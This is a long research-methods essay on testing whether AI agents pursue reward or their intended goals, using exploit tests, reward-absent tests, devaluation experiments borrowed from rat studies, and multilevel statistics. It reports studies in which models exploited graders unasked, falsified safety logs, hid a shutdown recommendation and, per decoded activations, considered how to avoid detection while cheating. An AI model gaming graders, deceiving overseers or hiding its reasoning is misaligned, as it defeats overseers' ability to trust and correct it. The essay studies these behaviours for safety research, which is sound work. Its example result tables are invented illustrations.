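| Model | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploits used when not asked |
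|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were about equally good at finding new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them at least five times as often without being asked. Its unprompted rate was about 70% of its rate when asked, compared with less than 15% for Qwen. Training also made Qwen better at finding exploits on request but did not significantly increase how often it used them unasked. A test that only asked models to look for exploits would have missed the difference in unprompted use between the two models.

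The comparison includes only one model from each family, and the models differ in more than their willingness to exploit. The unasked test also can't distinguish a model that is unwilling to exploit a flaw from one that hasn't noticed it, since a model busy solving a problem may never notice a flaw in the tests. A third version could point out the flaw without suggesting that the model use it. If Qwen still didn't exploit it, inattention would be an unlikely explanation.

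In a diversity experiment, every copy would need to take these tests in a domain that none of them trained on. Suppose the copy trained on one environment exploits 4% of graders unasked and 20% when asked, while the copy trained on 64 environments exploits 12% and 60%. The unasked rate triples, but for both copies it is a fifth of the asked rate, which measures ability, so greater skill could explain the whole rise. If the second copy exploited 36% unasked, that would be three fifths of its asked rate, and something besides skill would have to explain the difference.

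Greater willingness could still be a general habit of taking shortcuts past tests, regardless of what the model believes about the grader. To find out, researchers could combine the two methods by training paired copies on documents that make opposite claims about whether graders in the new domain penalise exploits. The copy that believes exploits lose marks should stop exploiting if it was seeking reward, but continue if it was acting out of habit.

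## Tests in which no reward is on offer

Experimenters can also test goals without setting up a conflict. In a *reward-absent test*, they take away the reward, or any sign of a grader, and see what the agent still does. Suppose an agent has trained on repairing computer programs, where it earned points for working repairs and for well-commented code. Experimenters could change its situation in three ways:

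- **The reward disappears but the task remains.** The agent gets another broken program, with a notice that this job earns no points.
- **An outcome loses its value.** The job still earns points, but a notice says that comments no longer count.
- **Nobody mentions a grader.** A person asks for the repair in an ordinary message, with no sign of tests or scores.

| Explanation | Reward disappears | Outcome loses its value | No grader mentioned |
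|---|---|---|---|
| Shared skill only | Same aims as a narrowly trained copy, with fewer errors | Same aims as a narrowly trained copy, with fewer errors | Same aims as a narrowly trained copy, with fewer errors |
| Larger stock of local heuristics | Each response continues wherever its trigger is present | Agent keeps pursuing the outcome | Responses continue if the job looks familiar |
| Unified drive toward the intended goal | Agent keeps working | Agent drops the outcome if it no longer serves the intended goal | Agent keeps working |
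| Unified drive toward reward | Effort falls or drifts once the agent believes nothing pays | Agent drops the outcome if it no longer pays | Agent works for whatever grader it imagines, or drifts if it imagines none |

When the reward is removed, an agent with the intended goal and an agent running on heuristics will both keep repairing the program. A reward-seeker will too if it overlooks the notice that the reward is gone. Continued effort is therefore weak evidence for any of these explanations, while a sharp drop in effort suggests that the agent was seeking reward.

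Many simulated agents never observe their reward, which goes only to the training algorithm, so switching it off after training cannot change their behaviour. Shah and colleagues instead removed the visible sign of reward in CoinRun by making the coin invisible. An agent that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward as before, because it had been bumping into the coin on its way to the end.

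Their sphere-visiting agent is more informative because it received its past reward as an observation. It followed its partner even in the wrong order and scored far worse than a random policy, although it could observe the penalties. A drive toward reward should have made it stop following. But its partners in training had always known the right order, so it had never needed to treat a penalty as a reason to leave a partner.

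The two unified drives should lead to the same behavior when an outcome loses its value for both. Telling them apart requires another goal-conflict test, with an outcome that has lost its value for only one drive, such as comments that the user no longer wants but the grader still rewards.

### Devaluation and extinction in rats

Psychologists developed these methods to find out whether an animal acts from habit or because it wants a particular result. In *outcome devaluation*, they make a reward unattractive after the animal has learned to earn it. In *extinction*, they let the animal perform the trained action but stop delivering the reward.

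In a 1982 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Adams, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some earned 100 pellets in training and others earned 500. Adams then gave some rats from each group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so they came to dislike the pellets. The other rats received the pellets and the injection at separate times. Finally, Adams let all the rats press the lever but gave them no pellets.

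Among the rats that had earned 100 pellets, those that now disliked the pellets pressed less. Their pressing was goal-directed, because it depended on whether they still liked the pellets. The aversion made little difference to the rats that had earned 500, because they had learned to press from habit.

The final test has to be free of pellets because a rat could otherwise relearn. A standard model explains why. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how brains and machines predict outcomes, describes two kinds of controller. A *model-based* controller works out the value of pressing from what pressing leads to:

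V = P(pellet | press) · u,

where u is the current value of a pellet. A *model-free* controller stores a single value, Q, for the action and updates it only after pressing:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the value of what the rat just received and α is the learning rate. Suppose V and Q are both 1 after training, and the aversion lowers u to 0. V falls to 0 at once, but Q stays at 1 because the rat was not pressing when it became ill.

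If the test delivered pellets, Q would start to fall too. With α = 0.1, ten presses that each earn a disliked pellet would lower Q to 0.35, while Q would stay at 1 for rats that still like pellets. The habitual rats would then look goal-directed. Without pellets, Q also falls to 0.35 after ten presses, but in both groups, so the difference between them doesn't change.

In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a particular lever in response to each signal to earn sugar pellets, and some then acquired an aversion to the pellets. When tested without pellets (in extinction), these rats pressed the correct lever as much as rats without the aversion. When pellets returned, the rats with the aversion pressed less (p < 0.001). Lost skill does not explain why the aversion had no effect in the first test, because the rats still pressed the correct lever.

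The experimenters also need to confirm that the devaluation worked, because otherwise they could mistake a rat that still likes the pellets for one acting out of habit. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats had three days of free pellets followed by lithium chloride, then a 10-minute test without reward. A day later, the experimenters let the rats earn pellets again for 15 minutes to check that they had come to dislike them.

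Long training does not always produce habits. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), extensively trained animals often keep responding after devaluation, and *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* found no significant effect of devaluation in any of three groups after extended training. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they had drunk some before the test. The amount of training is so a poor substitute for testing each agent.

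An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning. It can store which outcomes usually follow each action (the *successor representation*) and weight those outcomes by their current values. *Predictive representations* notes that this explains the early devaluation results as well as planning does. The distinction matters less for the question of goals, since both kinds of agent act on what an outcome is currently worth.

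### Shields without monsters

An artificial agent faced something close to devaluation in Monster Gridworld, a game that Shah and colleagues built in 2022. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no points, so they become useless once the monsters are gone.

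The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a grid without them. The researchers trained each kind of agent with ten random seeds for at least 3 billion steps, dropped the best and worst seeds, and ran each of the remaining eight for 100 episodes.

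| Training episodes | Shields collected after the monsters are gone | Apples collected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | More than the agents trained on 200 steps | Fewer than the agents trained on 200 steps |
| 100 steps | Almost the same as with 200 steps | Almost the same as with 200 steps |
| 200 steps | About as many as an agent moving at random | Most, together with the agents trained on 100 steps |

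Shah and colleagues plot these counts but don't give exact numbers. They describe the agents trained on 25 steps as having a goal partway between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are around. These agents could see the whole grid, including that it had no monsters, and they knew how to collect apples. Their continued interest in shields is therefore evidence against the idea that they were trying to maximise reward.

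The other agents' behaviour is harder to interpret. They stopped seeking shields when shields stopped being useful, as an agent pursuing reward would. But they had trained in grids without monsters, so they could have learned separate responses for grids with and without monsters. A better test would make shields useless in a way that was new to all the agents, such as by locking the monsters behind a wall.

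The experiment also varied the situations agents met within one game rather than the number of environments. Like the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, the longer episodes helped because they included situations where the two goals required different actions.

### Devaluation for agents trained on many environments

Work on artificial agents has borrowed the distinction between habits and goals more often than it has borrowed the devaluation test. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) builds simulated agents that plan, but search only among actions that their habits already make likely. Such an agent might be unable to reach a goal outside its habits, so in a devaluation test it could register that an outcome had become worthless and still fail to switch to another. A companion skill test should check that every agent can reach the alternative outcome.

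Machines have an advantage over rats as subjects because researchers can copy them exactly. For studies that induce a state in a machine, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing it over repeated runs with an identical copy that did not go through the experience. In a devaluation test, only one copy would go through the devaluation, so any consistent difference between the two would come from it. Researchers can also freeze the weights during the test to prevent slow relearning, but they still have to withhold feedback because a language model or an agent with memory can adapt within a single episode.

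How the outcome is devalued also matters for a language model. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states produced by a description in the model's input from states produced by the consequences of its own actions. A model told that an outcome is now worthless may only be continuing the text as a sensible person would. Letting the model earn the outcome and get nothing from it avoids this problem, but takes more work to set up.

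A diversity experiment can use devaluation to look for a shared goal. Suppose blue tokens earned points in all 64 training environments. The experimenters show each copy, in one environment, that blue tokens no longer earn anything, then test it in the others without giving any score. If a copy has a separate habit of collecting tokens in each environment, it should keep collecting them in the others. If one goal guides its behaviour in every environment, it should collect fewer tokens in all of them. Before the test, the experimenters would need to check that each copy understands that the change applies everywhere, since a copy that thinks it applies to only one environment has good reason to keep collecting tokens in the others.

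### Reasoning about graders that nobody mentioned

When a prompt does not mention a grader, a language model's behaviour depends on whether it imagines one. Its written reasoning can provide evidence of this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied such reasoning during o3's capabilities training. They define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. Reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader, or never decides whether it is in training, a test or real use.

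Metagaming increased during training in alignment tests, hard engineering tasks and games. A narrower measure, explicit suspicion of being in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests, although the model had not trained on any such tests. This suspicion stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not begun to suspect an alignment test everywhere.

The increase did not appear in every setting. In an online discussion, one of the researchers reported extensive reasoning about graders and hidden tests in ordinary bug-fixing tasks, but almost none in very simple coding tasks or in single questions about AI research. The researcher also reported almost none in most versions of a test where the user had explicitly permitted an action that might otherwise look risky.

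Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether the model was just writing more. In a test about falsifying safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. They also varied the incentives described in the prompt of a question-answering test. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training when they told the model that a high score would prevent its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would. The reasoning seems to have depended on whether the model had something to gain from a poor score, which a verbal habit alone would not explain.

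The study is less informative about what the model wanted. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, it considered more and more possible graders during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. All these results also track changes over the course of training, and none compare different numbers of environments.

The training that followed, which included safety training, had mixed effects.

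| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying safety logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The fall in the last row could mean that the model had learned to act well for good reasons, or that it still reasoned about the grader but no longer wrote that reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which.

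### Objections to the metagaming result

One critic objected to the definition of metagaming because a model sees only text, and the text does not show where the scenario ends. One prompt author might regard grading as outside the task, while another might expect the model to consider how someone will judge its work. To tell which applies, the model has to reason about why someone wrote the prompt, and that reasoning could itself count as metagaming. The critic cited an example in which o3 had to say whether a passage was part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. It is hard to see how o3 could answer without thinking about who was asking.

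A co-author of the post replied that the concept was loose and could be improved, but that many cases were clear. A model that decides not to cheat because a monitor might catch it, when the task mentions no monitor, is reasoning about something the task did not supply. The co-author added that the disputed example came from a passage about reasoning too tangled to classify, and accepted that the post should have made this clearer. The post describes metagaming as harmless in itself and broadly useful.

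The objection weakens metagaming as evidence of a goal, since a model whose goal is to do what the user intends also has reason to consider how the user will judge the result. It matters less for the narrower finding that o3 came to think about graders more often. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by publishing the exact rule they use to label each answer and having several people apply it to the same transcripts.

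The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, as the experiments with contrasting documents suggest, but argues that this depends heavily on context. In everyday use, the critic sees recent models do useful work without looking for a grader, and attributes most of their annoying behaviour to reflexes. The critic's proposed test, which is close to devaluation, is whether a behaviour changes when new evidence shows that it no longer serves its purpose. If it changes, the model is pursuing a goal, and otherwise the behaviour is a reflex. For example, a model may agree that a user dislikes its self-praise but keep praising itself, which would count as a reflex.

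The author replied that the critic gave too much weight to personal experience, and that other users regularly see models cheat on ordinary coding tasks. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in use, as one commenter suggested that long, unsupervised jobs lead to more cheating than short ones with frequent corrections. The critic also described an informal comparison. A model given a numerical score for its attempts pursued the score and neglected everything else, but it used the same criteria more sensibly when they were presented as a description of what the user wanted. Repeating this comparison on copies trained on different numbers of environments would test whether diversity makes a displayed score affect behavior more.

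### Grader awareness in activations

Researchers can also look for thoughts about grading that a model does not write down. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method of the same name, which trains a model to explain its own activations in words. In one case, the method revealed that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task.

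Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 applies the method to coding environments from training. The researchers decoded the activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and a Claude model judged whether the resulting explanations showed awareness of a grader. The judge called the awareness *nominal* if the tested model only registered that a grader existed, and *exploitative* if it considered how to satisfy the grader.

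Both kinds were more common in environments that Anthropic had classed as prone to exploitation of model-based graders, and the exploitative kind occurred almost nowhere else. Both kinds increased during training in those environments. This looks more like a response to particular graders than a drive that operates in every environment.

The decoded explanations are sometimes wrong, so the researchers compared them with a simpler measure. They recorded a model's activations on a sentence about writing code and on the same sentence with a mention of grading, took the difference, and checked how closely each transcript's activations matched it. The two measures broadly agreed. A third method, which breaks activations into a large set of features, did not find grader awareness. Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one.

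The researchers then suppressed grader awareness by *steering*, which means adding to or subtracting from a model's activations as it runs. This is similar to a reward-absent test, but it weakens the model's representation of the grader instead of changing the prompt. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct, or say that it had followed instructions. Its reward for such behaviour also fell. Steering mostly affected presentation, and the researchers saw no great increase in misaligned behaviour.

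Anthropic also found little grader awareness in transcripts from internal use. To test whether this explained differences in behaviour, the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use. The same presentation habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the prompts must also have influenced the behaviour, which we would expect if some of these habits were local heuristics. Steering can't show whether the habits come from a reflex triggered by signs of grading or from a real wish to please the grader, because it would weaken both.

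Almost all of the model's awareness of graders was missing from its written reasoning, and a monitor that read only that reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts than were flagged using decoded activations. Anthropic also describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, a low rate of metagaming in their written reasoning becomes weaker evidence that they aren't thinking about graders.

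### Noticing and responding

The main pitfall in all these tests is that a more capable agent may notice the missing reward sooner. Its behaviour would then change more than a weaker agent's, even if both cared about reward equally. Let d be the chance that an agent notices, r₁ the chance that it abandons the task if it notices, and r₀ the chance that it abandons the task anyway. The overall rate of abandoning the task is

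S = d·r₁ + (1 − d)·r₀.

Suppose every copy abandons 60% of tasks when it notices that no reward is on offer (r₁) and 5% when it doesn't notice (r₀). If the copy trained on one environment notices 20% of the time, it abandons 16% of its tasks. If the copy trained on 64 environments notices 80% of the time, it abandons 49%. The rate roughly triples even though both copies respond the same way when they notice. If the second copy abandoned 69% instead, its r₁ would have to be 85%, and only the rise from 49% to 69% would be evidence of a stronger response to missing reward.

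To estimate d, experimenters can give each copy a mixture of scored and unscored jobs and ask, in separate runs, which jobs are scored. Asking may prompt a copy to notice a difference it would otherwise have missed, so they should also use its reasoning or activations to record how often it notices unprompted. The two measures can differ. During the stretch of training in which o3 wrote more about alignment tests, it did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model's inclination to think about tests had changed, but not its ability to recognize them. Schulz and Scheuber also ask researchers to distinguish inclination from ability.

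Analysing only the attempts in which a copy noticed that no reward was on offer has the same flaw as matching checkpoints on transfer. It is better to make the absence of reward so obvious that every copy notices, and then ask the copies to confirm that they did. A language model may still not believe it is being told the truth, as o3 sometimes did not believe warnings about human review. Experimenters could use document training to make such a model believe that nobody grades a certain kind of job, and then test all the copies on jobs of that kind.

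## Analysing the results: a worked example

The laboratory that trained copies of one model on 1, 4, 16 and 64 environments now has its test results, which are invented for this example. In the goal tests, each copy chooses between outcome A, which it believes the grader will score higher, and outcome B, which the user asked for. In the companion tests, the copies' skill, k, was measured at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, respectively. The table shows two possible sets of choices.

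| Environments | k | Case one: chooses A | w | Case two: chooses A | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 62% | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 68% | 0.5 | 74% | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 73% | 0.5 | 88% | 1.0 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 78% | 0.5 | 97% | 1.4 |

Under the choice model P(A) = σ(k·w), the preference w is the log-odds of choosing A divided by k. For the last copy in case one, w is logit(0.78)/2.5 = 1.27/2.5 = 0.51. The preference stays at about 0.5 throughout case one, so greater skill accounts for the whole rise from 62% to 78%. In case two, skill accounts for the same 16 percentage points, and the other 19 require a stronger preference.

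The goal tests alone could not have separated the two cases, because they measure only the product k·w. The economic models of choice in *Nested logit* (2026) have the same problem, and economists work around it by fixing a unit. In *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), the unit is money. Setting the coefficient on cost to −1 turns the other coefficients into valuations.

The companion test does the same with an instruction, which counts as a preference of strength 1, so a w of 1.4 means the copy's own preference for A is 1.4 times as strong as an instruction. If told to pursue B, this copy would do so only 27% of the time, since σ(2.5 × (1 − 1.4)) ≈ 0.27.

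### Errors in k and in the choice model

Any error in k carries over into w. Suppose the copy trained on 64 environments in case two makes 400 choices. Chance variation in those choices gives w a standard error of about 0.12. If k has a standard error of 0.25, or 10% of its value, it contributes a further 0.14, and the combined standard error of w is about 0.18. Measuring k this precisely would take about 1,600 attempts with each instruction, because a copy that already prefers A almost never fails when told to pursue it.

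More attempts do not help if the companion test is biased. In case one, suppose the test is too easy to measure the last copy's full skill and gives k as 1.5 instead of 2.5. Then w comes out at 0.84, and the experimenters report a change of goal that never happened. The result in case two is less sensitive to this bias, because k would have to be about 7 to bring w back down to 0.5. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that measurements of AI tendencies often mix tendency with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty.

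The choice model may also be wrong. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, accidental contact with the other object capped a complete preference at about 80%. The plain model would turn that rate into w = 1.4 for an agent with k = 1 and w = 0.55 for an agent with k = 2.5. The preference would seem to have weakened by 60%, although it was complete in both agents. If ε is the accident rate, a better model is

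P(A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(k·w).

*Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) makes the general point that a logit coefficient can be recovered only by assuming how the random part of a choice is distributed. The experimenters can test the assumption in two ways. The first uses the companion tests again. If s_A and s_B are the success rates when the copy is told to pursue A and B, the model implies

½[logit(s_A) − logit(s_B)] = k·w,

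which should match the log-odds from the goal test. For the last copy in case two, both should be about 3.5.

The second check is to give the same copy harder versions of both tests. Its goals have not changed, so w should stay the same while k falls. If k drops from 2.5 to 1.25, the copy in case two should choose A 85% of the time instead of 97%. If it still chooses A 97% of the time, its choices do not depend on skill in the way the model assumes. It might pick a target before it starts and need skill only to reach it. Dividing by k would then be a mistake, and even the rise in case one could come from a change of goal.

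### Spread across environments

The percentages in case two combine tests from five families of environments. The experimenters averaged the log-odds across families and converted the result back to a percentage. Very different sets of preferences can have the same average, as this table of w in each family shows. The table assumes that k is the same in all five families.

| Family | 1 environment | 64 environments, unified drive | 64 environments, local goals |
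|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Web browsing | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Games | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Customer service | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.32 |

If the agent has a unified drive, w should have the same sign in every family, and its spread should fall as diversity rises. The sign would be positive for a drive toward reward and negative for a drive toward the intended goal. Local goals can also grow stronger with diversity, but they differ between families. In the last column, the copy sides with the user in 82% of customer-service tests and almost never in coding, spreadsheets or games. A plain average of its choice rates would be 80%, compared with 97% for the copy with a unified drive, so reporting both kinds of average gives an early warning.

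This comparison is less sensitive to errors in k than the average is. If the error in a copy's k is the same for every family, it multiplies all five values by the same factor, which cannot change their signs or the ratio of their spread to their average. In the table, that ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.11 under a unified drive and rises to 0.94 under local goals.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in 11 environments that offered a chance to act against what people wanted, such as by hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. Giving a model a goal, or making its goal conflict with people's, changed the rate of such actions in the expected direction in 92% of the cases with a clear effect. The researchers conclude from this agreement in direction that the models have a general propensity, and that the result is not a coincidence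 of particular environments. However, some of the environments were variations on one scenario, so they provide fewer than 11 independent confirmations.

Five families are also rather few. If the sign of w in each family were a coin toss, all five signs would match 6% of the time. With eight families, the chance of a full match falls below 1%.

Repeated attempts in one environment cannot replace tests in several. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) scored how similar an agent's attempts were in the features that predicted success, such as the number of steps and errors. Three agents built on Llama models scored between 0.31 and 0.35 when they repeated the same task, but only 0.07 to 0.09 across different tasks. An agent using GPT-4o solved about the same share of tasks as the largest Llama agent (25% and 26%), but scored 0.81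 across different tasks, compared with 0.07 for the Llama agent. The GPT-4o score comes from only 116 attempts, and the Llama agents ran in different software, so the size of that gap may have little to do with the models.

The format of the test can matter as much as the environment. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked language models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, in five formats. Preferences that held across formats accounted for 12.4% of the variation that distinguished one model from another, and the other 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. The analysis covered just five models, because three others gave too few usable answers, but the result held when Hung removed any one model or format. A diversity experiment should therefore use several formats of conflict test in each family, because a shared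 w might otherwise reflect a habit triggered by the format.

Hung also ran the analysis on simulated data in which format had no effect, to see how large a share chance alone could produce. The same check works for the spread of w. The experimenters simulate copies with identical preferences in every family, add realistic measurement error, and record the resulting spread. With 400 attempts per family, error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.12 in the unified column, so most of the 0.16 there is noise.

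### The training run as the unit of analysis

Suppose the experimenters train a new set of four copies, one at each diversity level, for each of six shuffles of their list of environments, which gives 24 copies. Each copy makes 400 choices in each of the five families, so the six copies at one diversity level make 12,000 choices in total. If those choices were independent, a rate of 62% would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. They are not independent, because all of a copy's choices reflect the same draw of environments and the same random seed.

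*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a rule for such cases: the unit of analysis is the level at which experimental conditions are independently redrawn, and each unit should contribute one summary number. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same rule to language models and warns that 200 test questions do not amount to 200 training seeds. Researchers often break the rule because of the compute that retraining requires. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that extra test episodes take little compute by comparison, and most of its results come from a single trained model.

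Retraining a model can change its behaviour far more than its skill. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, all using the same procedure. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 18.9 percentage points, 3.9 times that of the solve rate. With that much variation, an average over six runs has a standard error of 7.7 points, about 17 times the standard error calculated by treating choices as independent.

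Feng and colleagues attribute the variation to how weakly training constrains a behaviour. When they taught a model to use a polite phrase without any rule for when to use it, the phrase's frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Choices in a goal-conflict test are likely to be weakly constrained too, since training never required the agent to choose between the two outcomes. However, smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread.

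The experimenters should also plot every run, because an average can hide when a behaviour appears. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), misaligned behaviour set in at widely different points across seeds, but the averaged curves hid this variation. If reward-seeking appears abruptly at a level of environment diversity that differs between runs, the average will rise smoothly even though no single run does.

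### Fitting diversity and test type together

One equation covers the goal test and both companion tests:

logit P(A) = k·(w + t),

where t is 1 when the experimenters tell the copy to pursue A, −1 when they tell it to pursue B, and 0 when they give no instruction. The preference can then vary with diversity:

w = w₀ + γ·log₄E + u + v,

where E is the number of environments, u is the copy's departure from the average for its diversity level, and v is a further departure for each family. The *interaction* of diversity with test type is γ, the change in w with each fourfold increase in environments. It measures how much the choices shift beyond what the companion tests predict. It is 0 in case one and about 0.3 in case two.

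An ordinary regression on log-odds would give a misleading interaction between diversity and test type. In case one, the goal does not change, but k rises by 0.5 at each step while the log-odds in the goal test rise by only 0.25, because w is 0.5. The analysis therefore has to estimate how diversity affects w directly.

The simplest analysis is to calculate w for each copy, fit a straight line to the four copies from each shuffle, and treat the six slopes as the data. Suppose the slopes in case two are 0.05, 0.52, 0.38, 0.08, 0.49 and 0.28. Their average is 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.51, so w probably rose.

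A multilevel model, which estimates variation between runs, families and attempts together, is a useful check on this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for Bayesian models of this kind. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore such levels gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they did not.

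### How many runs to train

The number of shuffles needed depends on how much w varies between runs. The results of Feng and colleagues allow a rough guess. A standard deviation of 18.9 points around their average of 63% is about 0.8 in log-odds. Dividing by 1.75, the average k in this example, gives a standard deviation of 0.46 for w. A line through four equally spaced diversity levels then has a slope with a variance, V, of 0.46²/5, or about 0.042. To have an 80% chance of detecting a slope γ at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters need about

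n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·V/γ² + 2

shuffles, where the 2 allows for the small sample.

| Rise in w from 1 to 64 environments | γ | Shuffles | Copies to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 11 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 36 | 144 |

Failure disclosure in arithmetic puzzles may vary more or less than goals do, so a pilot with a few repeated runs would estimate V better. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains such calculations for reinforcement learning and how they fail when their assumptions do not hold.

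A pilot can also show whether to spend the budget on runs, families or attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate random variation between attempts from real differences between tasks. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, did something similar for small maze agents and split the variation into parts due to the training seed, the map, their combination and chance in the test. With R runs and F families, the equivalent formula for the variance of the average w is

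Var = σ²_run/R + σ²_run×family/(R·F) + σ²_noise/(R·F) + σ²_family/F.

The last term applies only to claims about families outside the test. Suppose the first three variances are 0.21, 0.06 and 0.014. With six runs and five families, their terms add up to about 0.037. Doubling the attempts in every test barely changes this total, while doubling the runs halves it. Only adding families reduces the last term. Reveron-Fonseca faced the same limit with a test of only 64 maps. For one kind of agent, adding seeds could never have made the estimate of success on new maps accurate to within 5 points.

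Reducing each run to a label such as "unified" or "not unified" discards information. Reveron-Fonseca needed 11 seeds to detect a 10-point gap in success between two kinds of agent, but 93 to detect a 10-point gap in the share of runs that passed a threshold for having learned the task. When the same 30 trained agents were tested again, the label changed for 8 of them.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

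The experimenters should write down what will count as a change of goal before they see any results. A rule for this example might be:

- **Goals shifted** if the interval for the average slope excludes zero and the average is at least 0.1 in either direction.
- **Goals did not shift** if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
- **A unified drive emerged** if goals shifted, w has the same sign in every family at 64 environments, and its spread fell by more than the simulations attribute to chance.
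- **Undecided** in all other cases.

Requiring a minimum effect size prevents a tiny but statistically significant effect from settling the question. Reveron-Fonseca set a threshold of 15 percentage points for the advantage of an agent with memory over an equally large agent without memory that was told the time. The measured advantage was statistically significant but only 3.3 points, so the hypothesis was classed as unsupported. An earlier comparison had shown a gap of 25 points, most of which came from the memory agent's ability to keep track of time.

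The second condition is harder to meet than the first. If the six slopes in case one average zero but vary as much as those in case two, their interval runs from −0.21 to 0.21. The preference at 64 environments could then be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1. Six shuffles are therefore enough to detect the change in case two, but too few to show that there was no change in case one. Showing that would take at least 19 shuffles, or 76 copies, even if the estimated slope were exactly zero.

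Writing the rule down does not help if the experimenters have already tuned the tests to produce an effect. They might adjust a conflict test until the copy trained on 64 environments chooses A, then find that the copy trained on one environment chooses it less often. Some of that difference would arise because they selected the test for its result on the first copy. Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem because the behaviour they studied was rare. They tried out changes to their environments on randomly chosen models and conditions to avoid favouring any of them. In the diversity experiment, the experimenters could tune the tests on spare copies from all four levels. They should also hold back several families until the analysis is final, as Reveron-Fonseca did with a set of maps opened only once.

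### Two reference agents

Before they test the 24 copies, the experimenters need evidence that their procedure can detect a unified drive. They can build one agent with a planted unified goal, such as choosing whatever the grader is said to prefer, and another with planted local goals, such as favouring the grader in coding and the user in customer service. Both should start from the same model and end with about the same skill and average w. If they differ only in the spread of w, the procedure has to detect that difference to tell them apart.

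The experimenters should plant the unified goal in some families and test for it in others, because an agent trained to favour the grader in all five test families might have learned five separate habits that produce the same results. They should also check independently that the planting worked, since a weakly planted goal makes a sound test look faulty. The user-pleasing agent that Højmark and colleagues built leaned less towards the grader as they used more varied training data and trained for longer.

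Comparing the two agents can also reveal a fault in the companion test. If planting a goal raises the estimate of k without making the agent better at reaching either outcome on its own, the test is measuring goals as well as skill.

Suppose the experimenters build ten versions of the unified agent with different seeds and the procedure detects only six. It would then miss a unified drive of that strength 40% of the time. If the experimenters initially put the probability of such a drive at 50%, and the procedure raises false alarms 5% of the time, a negative result should lower their estimate only to about 30%. If the procedure detected 95% of planted drives, the same result would lower it to 5%. Testing weaker versions of the planted goal would show how strong a drive has to be before the procedure can detect it.

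### Reading the results

| Result | Permitted reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
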